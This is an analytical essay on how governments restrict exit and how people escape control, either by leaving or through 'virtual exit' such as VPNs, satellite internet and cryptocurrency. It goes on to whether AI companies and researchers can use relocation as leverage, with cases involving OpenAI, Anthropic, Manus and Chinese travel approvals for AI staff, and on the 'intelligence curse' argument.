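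The nearest documented system is Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police, phone and checkpoint data to pick out people the authorities considered suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. Officials were using the platform to look for supposed extremists, and these figures don't show that it identified them correctly, only that a ruthless government may act on weak predictions.

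Suppose a million people are about to travel and 1,000 of them intend never to return. A program correctly flags 90 per cent of the would-be emigrants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Would-be emigrants | Other travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Only about 8 per cent of the people the program flags mean to emigrate, so a state that stops everyone flagged wrongly stops about 11 travellers for each emigrant it catches. Even if the program wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the 999,000 other travellers, the state would still stop 999 of them along with the 900 emigrants.

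Whether false alarms matter to the ruler depends on how much he loses from each kind of mistake. A cancelled business trip might lose the state a contract, while keeping a chip designer might be worth a hundred such trips. He doesn't have to ban everyone the program flags. Border officers could question all 10,890 for 20 minutes each, which would take 3,630 hours, about a year's work for two people. If the officers released a tenth of the emigrants and nine-tenths of the other travellers, they would stop 810 emigrants and 999 others. False alarms are therefore a much stronger objection to automatic bans than to using predictions to decide whom to question.

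But emigrants will adapt. Once they know that selling a flat attracts attention, they will keep it and buy a return ticket, and the program will flag fewer than 90 per cent of them. A ruler who wants to keep a small number of people he can already identify, such as particular engineers, has little need to predict who will leave, because a watch list stops them whatever they intend.

### Where do the controls fail?

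Digital checks at airports do not stop people from crossing a border on foot through a forest. Ukraine is a useful test because it has barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving since Russia's invasion, though it is a democracy under attack and not an entrenched regime. The BBC found in 2023 that nearly 20,000 men had crossed its borders illegally and that guards had caught about 21,000 others. About half of these attempts succeeded, although some men drowned in rivers. Russia would have to guard a border with Kazakhstan that is roughly 7,600 kilometres long and mostly open steppe. In North Korea, fences and guards probably do more than any software to keep people in.

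People can also buy their way out. Ukrainian men paid for false certificates of ill health, and in 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the heads of all the regional recruitment offices over corruption. Digital records make bribery harder in one way, because a supervisor can see who changed an entry. But a corrupt database administrator can sell a clean record that works at every crossing, whereas a traveller with a paper file had to bribe a guard at a particular one.

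Faulty data stop people whom the state has no reason to hold. UNN describes a 24-year-old Russian reservist who answered a summons in November 2025 but was listed in the register as having failed to appear. He learned of his travel ban at passport control in Krasnodar. Face recognition could not have prevented this, because the officers had identified him correctly and the error was in his record. Such mistakes do the Russian state little direct harm, but they give men who have no summons a reason to leave before one appears. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) found indirect evidence that many Russians were looking into leaving at short notice because of rumours of another call-up.

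Most governments also need their citizens to travel. In 2024 mainland Chinese residents crossed the border about 291 million times, counting both directions and trips to Hong Kong and Macau. They went to sign contracts, study and see relatives. Some left with valid papers and never came back, and border officials cannot know what a student will decide after three years abroad. Some of the men whom Ukraine let out for short trips as volunteer drivers also failed to return. A government can demand a deposit or keep the traveller's family at home, but these old methods work only on people with something to lose. In 2015 ten members of Eritrea's football team refused to fly home from Botswana, although their government had long punished the relatives of people who fled.

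A state's control over exit can also depend on its neighbours. Russians can cross into Belarus without routine passport checks, and conscripts who could not fly from Moscow used to fly from Minsk. In April 2026 Belarusian border officials confirmed that they could see Russian travel bans in a database the two countries share. Seven of the 11 conscripts who told Go by the Forest they had tried this route failed to get out. But a neighbour can stop cooperating, as Hungary did with East Germany in 1989.

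## Can people escape a regime's control without moving?

Virtual exit means escaping a state's control without leaving its territory, and it works against only some of the state's powers. A Russian conscript whom border officers turn back at the airport can still read a banned newspaper on his phone. People may also hide their messages from the police or hold savings that no bank can freeze. But the police can still arrest them, the army can still conscript them, and the tax office can still tax any wages their employers report.

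A ruler usually loses less when people escape his control without moving than when they emigrate. A nurse who watches foreign films at home, for example, still works her shifts.

### Western television in East Germany

By the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, and one historian wrote that they emigrated collectively every night. Most scholars assumed this undermined the regime. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested the assumption with a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter before the Wall fell. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, where 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other seven districts surveyed.

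Discontented people may choose to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading. Comparing districts with and without the signal largely avoids this problem. Suppose support for the regime, on a four-point scale, is 0.13 points higher where the signal arrives, and the share of people who watch is 62 percentage points higher. If the signal affects only the people who watch because of it, it raised their support by 0.13/0.62, or about 0.21 points. The actual estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 points, which Kern and Hainmueller describe as an increase of 11 to 15 per cent. Viewers were also much happier with how they could spend their free time, so entertainment probably explains the result better than news does.

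Applications to emigrate were also lower where people could receive West German television. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without reception averaged 6.03 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in those with at least partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials claimed that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they may have exaggerated, but in August 1988 the Politburo lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes.

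Horz and Marbach's evidence suggests the opposite, since they found that more people from counties with Western television were in prison for trying to escape. Television could have made most viewers more content while giving a determined few more reason to flee. Both findings are uncertain, because the visa comparison covers only 16 counties and the prison result weakens when the largest towns are excluded.

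Kern later concluded that Western broadcasts had not helped to spread the protests of 1989, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). His conclusion weakens the idea that pictures of the refugee trains brought people into the streets, although people without Western television could still hear the news on the radio or from relatives.

### What did Chinese students do with an open internet?

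China blocks many foreign websites with a system known as the Great Firewall. To study what happens when people get a free way around it, Chen and Yang (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They set aside 331 who already used a tool for reaching blocked sites and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the rest a good one free for 18 months.

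Of the students who received only the tool for bypassing censorship, 55 per cent activated it. Of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86 per cent activated it within a week. Among those who actively used the tool, fewer than 5 per cent regularly looked at foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. Newsletters about foreign news outlets had little effect. Quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer from the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition worked much better, and students went on reading after the payments stopped. About 23 per cent of this group later paid to keep their access. They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, but were no more likely to protest. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*,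 a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, they were 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad.

These were mostly elite students, for whom a foreign degree was a realistic plan, and the experiment did not show how many of them eventually left. Little of what they learned spread to others. When one student read about a censored event, her roommate became about 13 percentage points more likely to correctly answer a question about it.

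When a censor blocks something people already use, many find a way around the block. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample studied by the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, the average daily number of users whose posts were tagged with a location in mainland China fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 per cent carried on. They needed a VPN, or virtual private network, which routes a connection through a server elsewhere. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

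Many of these people then looked at other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts in the sample rose more than sixfold that day. The newcomers mostly followed entertainers, but views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People who only wanted their photographs back came across politics on the way, so the effect did not depend on anger at the censor. But users who attach locations to their posts may be unusual, and the study doesn't show that the newcomers did anything to trouble the government.

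A censor therefore does best to block a service before people depend on it, or to have a domestic substitute ready.

### Russia's blocks and its state messenger

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company that carries it may still know who wrote to whom and when. A VPN keeps the local internet provider from seeing which sites a person visits, but the provider may notice the VPN itself, and she has to trust the VPN's operator instead. Neither tool protects her if the police make her unlock her phone or if a member of her group chat is an informer.

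Russians had years to get used to foreign apps before their government began restricting those apps. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes the 2026 crackdown, in which the government blocked WhatsApp and pushed people towards MAX, a state-backed messenger. Critics warn that the security services could use MAX to track people, which its owner, VK, denies. Some Russians keep MAX on a separate phone, and sources close to the Kremlin said that even loyal officials do this.

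In March 2026 Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times, 14 times as often as a year earlier. The number of new users was probably smaller, because people whose VPN stops working download another. Using a VPN remains legal, but the regulator has restricted hundreds of them. Since April, banks, government offices and large online shops have turned away visitors who have a VPN switched on.

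TechRadar's *Russia turns to AI filters to hunt down VPNs in 2.2-billion-ruble crackdown* reports that the regulator has added machine learning to its national filter. The software can't read encrypted traffic, but it looks for packet sizes and timing typical of a VPN. It apparently helps staff decide what to block. Telecom companies say this analysis misclassifies 5 to 6 per cent of traffic, and broad blocks have also cut off unrelated websites and business systems.

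The Russian messaging app MAX had more than 109 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, according to its owner. Yet CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones in Russia has started to grow for the first time since the blocks. Many people evidently use both apps and move in and out of the state's view several times a day.

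### Iran's shutdowns

Encryption doesn't help people when their government cuts off the internet. Iran cut nearly all internet access for 20 days in January 2026 while it suppressed nationwide protests, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. It imposed a second shutdown of about 88 days when the United States and Israel attacked in late February. Even afterwards, Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach through a VPN, according to users cited in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026).

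A limited group of Iranians has kept unrestricted internet access. This is the reverse of a selective exit ban, because the state lets through the people whose work requires contact with the outside world and blocks everyone else. These exemptions make a long shutdown much easier for the government to sustain.

Satellite internet is harder to cut, because a terminal connects directly to satellites that a foreign company controls. The American government reportedly sent thousands of terminals for Starlink, the service run by SpaceX, into Iran. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes a deputy communications minister as saying that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity in a crisis instead. That would also stop factories and government offices, so enough terminals could raise *D* greatly.

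Starlink users would still depend on SpaceX and Washington. Tehran Times' *Reuters: US sought to activate Starlink in Iran after strikes*, an Iranian account of a Reuters report, says successive American administrations have asked the company to switch the service on or off in various countries. Iran has also complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The union's board found that Norway, which helped register the network, had broken the rules, but the board had no power to suspend the satellites' frequencies. At home, Iran has disrupted Starlink signals and arrested internet users.

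### What can cryptocurrency move?

Computers in many countries keep the record of who owns a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, and whoever holds a secret key can transfer the money. A saver can send it abroad without a bank's approval, or cross a border carrying only the key. This gives ordinary people roughly the protection from rulers that Montesquieu thought bills of exchange gave merchants. Cryptocurrency can also support protest at home. During the Belarusian protests of 2020, a fund called BYSOL used it to help people who had lost their jobs for taking part.

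Bitcoin users are most exposed when converting between bitcoin and ordinary money. Their wages arrive in a bank account, the bank can see a payment to an exchange, and exchanges usually ask for identification. Bitcoin's record of transactions is also public and permanent, so once police connect one address to a name, they can often trace other payments. Bitcoin's price swings widely. Stablecoins avoid this because companies tie them to the dollar, but the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it.

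Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2020 that about $50 billion worth had left East Asia, chiefly China, within a year. It treated this as an upper limit on capital flight, because traders also send coins abroad for other reasons. The sum was less than 2 per cent of China's foreign reserves. China nevertheless banned all cryptocurrency trading in 2021.

Chainalysis counted $4.18 billion leaving Iran's cryptocurrency exchanges in 2024, about 70 per cent more than the year before and roughly 1 per cent of national output. It attributed much of the rise to people moving savings out of a collapsing currency. That December the central bank temporarily stopped the exchanges from taking payments in rials. But the regime also benefits from cryptocurrency, because the Revolutionary Guards use it to get round sanctions. By late 2025, Chainalysis linked about half of the cryptocurrency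 flowing into Iran to them.

Some states have responded with digital currencies, which a central bank issues and can monitor. China has tested one since 2020. In an early trial in Shenzhen, the authorities held a lottery for money that expired if the winners did not spend it within a week. Russian law required the largest banks to offer a digital rouble from September 2026. People could still hold bitcoin, but if a state currency replaced cash, buying bitcoin from a neighbour would leave a record. In China the change is smaller than it sounds, because most people already pay through apps whose records the state can obtain.

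### Could online communities compete with governments?

The American investor Balaji Srinivasan thinks virtual exit could go much further. In *The Network State* (2022), he proposes that people with shared values form an online community, then buy land together in many places, and finally win diplomatic recognition. Governments would have to compete with these communities for members.

Existing projects depend heavily on ordinary states. Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, set many of its own rules under a 2013 law. Honduras's Congress repealed that law in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera has claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation, but its claim rests on treaties between governments.

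Since 2014, Estonia's e-residency scheme has let foreigners run an Estonian company online, and more than 100,000 have joined. The scheme gives them no right to live in Estonia and no protection from their own police. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia stopped accepting applications from Russians and Belarusians, who live under two of Europe's most entrenched regimes.

Supporters can plausibly reply that a network needn't defeat any police force, because it can help its members find jobs, flats and friends in another country. Emigrant communities have long done the same. But the pressure on the ruler then comes from emigration, and members still need a state that will admit them.

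### Does virtual exit put pressure on rulers?

In the game that Clark and colleagues analysed, staying quietly is worth 0 to a citizen. If foreign films and private conversations raise that value to *v*, she will leave after a failed protest only if *E* is greater than *v*. With *E* at 0.3 and *L* at 1.5, her threat to leave was credible when staying was worth 0. If *v* is 0.4, the threat is no longer credible and the government can ignore her. These private escapes relieve pressure on a ruler as emigration does, but without anyone leaving, so he has good reason to tolerate entertainment that does not threaten him.

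The connection can also strengthen her position. News of life abroad may raise *E*, as it seems to have done for the Beijing students, and private messages may make protest easier by helping people find one another before the police find them. Evidence from East Germany and China suggests that most people want entertainment first, so the calming effect is probably stronger in quiet times. A sudden ban can change that by taking away what made life bearable.

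Russia's internet blocks irritated enough people to matter. Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1 per cent in February 2026 to 65.6 per cent in April, according to a state pollster, though rising prices, taxes and the war also contributed. Senior officials were annoyed too, because they needed Telegram to bring out voters for the ruling party. In April Putin told lawmakers that relying solely on bans was "counterproductive", but he did not offer to govern differently. Officials have since considered capping each person's foreign internet traffic, according to UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic*.

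Such a ruler holds back mostly because he needs the network himself, and he can reduce that need. Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026) quotes an Iranian official as saying that domestic banking, ride-hailing and messaging keep working when the government cuts the outside connection. He admitted that the national network was behind schedule. Each service added to that network will make the next shutdown less disruptive for the government.

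## Can AI companies and researchers use relocation as leverage?

Governments that want advanced AI depend on a fairly small number of people who know how to build it and carry much of that knowledge in their heads. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Losing such people should harm a state more than losing the same number of ordinary taxpayers, so *L* ought to be high.

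Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have successfully used a threat to leave, though against their own board. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Nobody could stop the staff from resigning, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. But they would not have had to leave the country, and Microsoft already had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

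### What holds an AI company in place?

A company that leaves a country needs somewhere else to run its models. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht asks whether American allies could attract a leading AI developer, and compares the computing power on each side of the Atlantic. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was about to get roughly a million Amazon chips at a single 2.2-gigawatt site. Europe's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total. The comparison leaves out Europe's private data centres and treats different chips as equal, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

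Data centres can't move, but a company that moved to Paris might keep renting American ones. Leicht doubts that Washington would allow this, because it could use export controls to block both remote access and chip shipments. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to comply. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the commerce department later lifted the restrictions after Anthropic worked to address its concerns.

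Money and customers also make it hard for companies to move. AI developers have to raise enormous sums, mostly from American investors. Leicht adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI, and that moving abroad would have made this nearly impossible.

Researchers can move more easily than their employers, but they still face obstacles. A foreigner in the United States on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing or quitting a job to find another sponsor or leave. If she leaves, she may not be able to return. A researcher who does classified work needs a security clearance, which is usually useless abroad.

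### Did threats to leave change the policies of elected governments?

In May 2023, the European Parliament wanted the EU's draft AI Act to impose new duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would cease operating in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, called this attempted blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU passed the law in 2024 with duties for these models, and OpenAI opened several European offices.

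The law was milder than some of its drafts, but Altman's remark probably had little to do with that. OpenAI had been lobbying privately since 2022 against treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk. France and Germany, which had AI companies of their own to protect, also pressed for lighter rules.

California faced similar warnings over SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and face lawsuits over certain disasters. OpenAI wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies,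 so he may well have worried about losing them, but his stated objection was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size instead of how people used them. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco throughout.

Wiener's reply applies to the European case too. When a law covers everyone who sells in a territory, a company can escape it only by giving up its customers there. Suppose a company makes a profit of 20 a year in Europe and complying with a new law would cost it 3 a year. If it left, it would lose the 17 it could still make by complying, so the government can ignore a threat to leave. The threat becomes credible only if compliance costs more than 20.

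A threat can also have some effect without anyone making it openly. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its conversion into a more conventional company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had discussed leaving California if the state resisted. OpenAI denied having such a plan, and Altman later said he had told California's attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave if he sued. When the attorney general accepted the conversion that October, he listed a commitment to remain in California among the concessions he had won, so OpenAI received some credit for agreeing to do what it said it had always intended.

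Companies have more leverage before they build. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew from a large data centre project in north-east England. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to high energy costs and concern about future copyright law. The government had earlier said it would not let AI companies use copyrighted works. Within days of withdrawing, OpenAI said it would more than double its British workforce. It evidently objected more to expensive electricity than to operating in Britain, and a government could hardly tell from this how much a change in copyright law would help attract investment.

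### Who tried to attract Anthropic in 2026?

Anthropic had a stronger reason to leave than any of these companies. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. The label restricted how other military suppliers could work with Anthropic. President Trump also told government agencies to stop using its products.

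Several foreign politicians saw an opportunity:

- London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting the company to expand in the city and accusing the Trump administration of trying to intimidate it, according to MyJoyOnline.
- DW's *AI* (2026) describes a letter from Matthias Mieves, a German member of parliament, asking his government and the European Commission to offer the company a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich. He admitted that the chance of success was low.
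- British officials prepared proposals that ranged from a larger London office to a second stock market listing. This rests on unnamed sources of the *Financial Times*, as Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) makes clear.
- Austria asked the European Commission in June to explore bringing Anthropic into the EU, after the American order against foreign users, as McCann (2026), in *Anthropic in the EU?*, reports.

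Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco. In April it announced London offices with room for 800 people, when it employed about 200 there. Rowan Wilkinson of the British think tank Chatham House told The National that the dispute might have hastened the expansion, and that the expansion might be a signal to Washington. But she thought Britain's taxes and supply of skilled people would probably have led Anthropic to expand there within a few years anyway.

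Leicht argues that foreign invitations gave Anthropic no leverage, because it could not realistically leave and the Trump administration knew this. In Clark and colleagues' game, this means that Anthropic's exit payoff, *E*, was negative. He also thinks a loud public offer could hurt the company, by letting the administration call it disloyal and forcing Anthropic to turn the offer down. The American government's behaviour fits his argument. It kept fighting for the label in court, and it issued the June order two months after Anthropic announced the London offices.

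Anthropic did better by suing, but its partial win was not enough. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one of the label's two legal bases invalid and called the government's action unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other basis by two votes to one. The law firm commentary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that one win was enough for the government to make using Anthropic's models risky for government contractors. Anthropic has also challenged the appeals court's ruling.

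### How China reached a company that had already left

Manus, a Chinese start-up, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Early that year it had released an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and had then raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. The move got round American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Manus did not ask Chinese regulators for approval.

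Manus could leave so easily partly because it ran its software on Western models instead of building its own, so it had no large data centre to abandon. It took mainly its engineers and their code to Singapore.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to press reports. China's commerce ministry began investigating within days. In March the authorities summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving. Five unnamed sources told Business Standard's reporters about the ban, which the Chinese government does not seem to have announced. But on 27 April China's planning agency published an order to cancel the sale, as CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026), a state media report, confirms.

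China had no obvious way to undo a sale between an American company and a Singaporean one, and Manus's staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices. But the two founders were in China, and several of the earlier investors did much of their business there. Meta also risked losing its revenue from China, which made up about 11 per cent of its total in 2024 and came largely from exporters advertising to foreigners. Singapore offered little resistance. According to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), its government said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

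Manus's earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, agreed to buy it back for about $2 billion. On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders in charge. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, citing the *Financial Times*, had reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban, that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, and that Tencent would be the largest shareholder, with a minority stake.

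Manus therefore kept its home in Singapore but lost its American buyer. Its move won no visible concession for other Chinese companies. A person briefed on the order told the *Financial Times* that the order's aim was mostly to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit with Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Carl Li, a lawyer at a Chinese firm, concluded that regulators may now consider where a technology came from and the founders' nationality, not only where a company has its legal home. Changing a company's address takes a founder a few weeks but doesn't change where the product was developed, so start-ups have a reason to leave China before they develop anything Beijing wants to keep.

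### Travel approvals for AI staff

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had begun to require some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (carried by the Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Such rules had long applied to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned firms, and some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their trips. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials chose people by their importance to the country and not only by rank or employer.

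In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. These families can no longer go abroad first without approval and wait for the executive to join them from a conference. The Business Times, which carries the report, says officials had already told several people about the requirement and planned to extend it to more people over time.

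Everything known about these approvals comes from unnamed sources. The ministry concerned did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it. China's planning agency also denied a related report, saying it had never required technology companies to refuse foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. But the travel reports are consistent with China's published exit rules on technological security and with the treatment of Manus's founders.

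If the reports are right, these engineers have lost some of their freedom to leave because they are valuable, much as Domar argued Russian peasants did. The government may also pay them well and fund their work, but it does not need to offer them political rights.

The policy may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier, before they become important enough to need approval, a weakness that Bloomberg's reports mention. Suppose that for a 24-year-old engineer, working in China is worth 90, being free to leave later is worth another 10, and working abroad is worth 95. She stays if she expects to keep that freedom, because 100 is more than 95, but leaves if she expects to lose it, because staying is then worth only 90. The government would keep its established engineers for now and lose some of the people who would have replaced them.

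### Where do AI researchers train and work?

Whether she can go also depends on how freely AI researchers move. The American research group MacroPolo traced the authors of a sample of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
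| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China trains many more of these researchers than it used to and keeps more of them. The share of researchers working outside the country where they earned their first degree fell from 55 to 42 per cent. These figures are several years old and miss many people at companies that no longer publish their best work.

Researchers who do emigrate tend to stay abroad. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. But China depends less on emigrants returning than it once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek's success with such a team suggests that the Chinese government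 can replace any one researcher more easily than her salary implies.

The United States has meanwhile become harder to enter. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. That is a tenth of a year's salary for a company that pays a researcher $1 million, but most of a year's salary for a university that pays $120,000. Foreigners already studying in the United States could generally switch to the visa without the payment. The government then changed the visa lottery to favour higher-paid applicants. A famous researcher in Beijing can therefore still expect an American company to bring her in, but a promising unknown one, who unlike her can still leave China without special approval, has a worse chance than before.

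Other countries have tried to benefit. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

### Protection from abuse or escape from the law?

Relocation looks like a safeguard when a government punishes a company for refusing to help it surveil its own citizens. Anthropic could go to court, and it won one of its two cases. A company in a country without independent courts may have no protection except being based abroad, and the Manus case suggests that this works only if its founders, their families and its investors are also beyond the government's reach.

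As a gradual remedy, Leicht proposes that allied democracies host a sizeable minority of American companies' computing power and staff, so that those companies have a credible alternative if Washington goes too far. But he says the hosts should offer, among other things, looser copyright and data protection rules and lower corporate taxes. Any company could also use this alternative to resist a safety law that voters support.

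Competition for AI companies could also leave every state with weaker rules than it wants. Suppose hosting a company is worth 10 to a state, and lax safety rules anywhere expose every state to a harm of 6. The company is in state A, which has strict rules, so A gets 10 and its neighbour B gets nothing. If B offers lax rules and the company moves there, B gets 4 and A is left with −6. A may keep the company by relaxing its own rules first, which leaves A with 4 and B with −6. Both states are then worse off than when A's rules were strict.

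Laws that cover everyone who sells in a territory reduce this danger, because a company cannot avoid them by moving. They work less well against harm that comes from training or testing a model, which a company can do in a country where it sells nothing. The states that supply chips or computing power could set common conditions for those who use them. But a company would then have fewer places to go if those states abused their power. How far such conditions are wise therefore depends on whether courts and voters can still correct those governments.

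### Does anyone else benefit?

Scarce experts mostly win concessions for themselves, as Russia's programmers did, but they can also make demands on behalf of other people. Anthropic's refusal concerned the surveillance of Americans in general, most of whom have no bargaining power over the Pentagon. But a refusal protects the public only if the government can't get the same service elsewhere. If five companies could do the work and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others did, the chance of all five refusing would be about 33 per cent, so the government would probably find a supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Hegseth moved against Anthropic, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

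The companies' decisions affect one another, however. Punishing one company may frighten the rest, but employees can also pressure several employers at once. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

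## Would a ruler who no longer needs workers care if people left?

Governments may compete for a few hundred AI researchers while needing most other people less, because the systems those researchers build could do much of the work people do now. An entrenched ruler would then lose little if an ordinary citizen emigrated, so her threat to leave would not influence him.

### The argument for an "intelligence curse"

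Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Many of them are rentier states, which live mainly on income that needs little work or tax from their citizens. Drago and Laine think AI could put every government in that position. Their argument has four steps:

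1. AI does most work better and more cheaply than people can.
2. States and companies then get most of their income from AI and little from people's work.
3. They lose their reason to pay for the schools, infrastructure and fair courts that made people productive.
4. People who have no work to withhold and little money can no longer demand better treatment.

Drago and Laine assume that governments look after citizens because citizens bring in revenue and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. They focus on welfare and say little about emigration, but a threat to leave also depends on the ruler needing people.

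*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anybody sets out to seize power. People influence a state deliberately when they vote, but they also influence it because it cannot collect taxes, run offices or fight wars without them. The paper argues that this second influence is easy to overlook because it has been present in every state so far. If each ministry and company replaces people to save money, the influence could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

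Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, draws on a review of research to argue that rulers first shared power because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. Most European laws extending the vote to everyone came around major wars. Automation could remove both needs. Von Knebel admits that democracy is too recent to offer many cases and that other causes are hard to rule out.

### How far has AI replaced workers?

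By late 2026, AI had affected hiring much more than total employment. Drago and Laine had predicted that companies would first hire fewer junior staff and only later dismiss people. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Programming is among the most exposed occupations, yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. Evidently, something other than writing code, such as testing it or deciding what to build, still kept most of the extra work from leading to releases.

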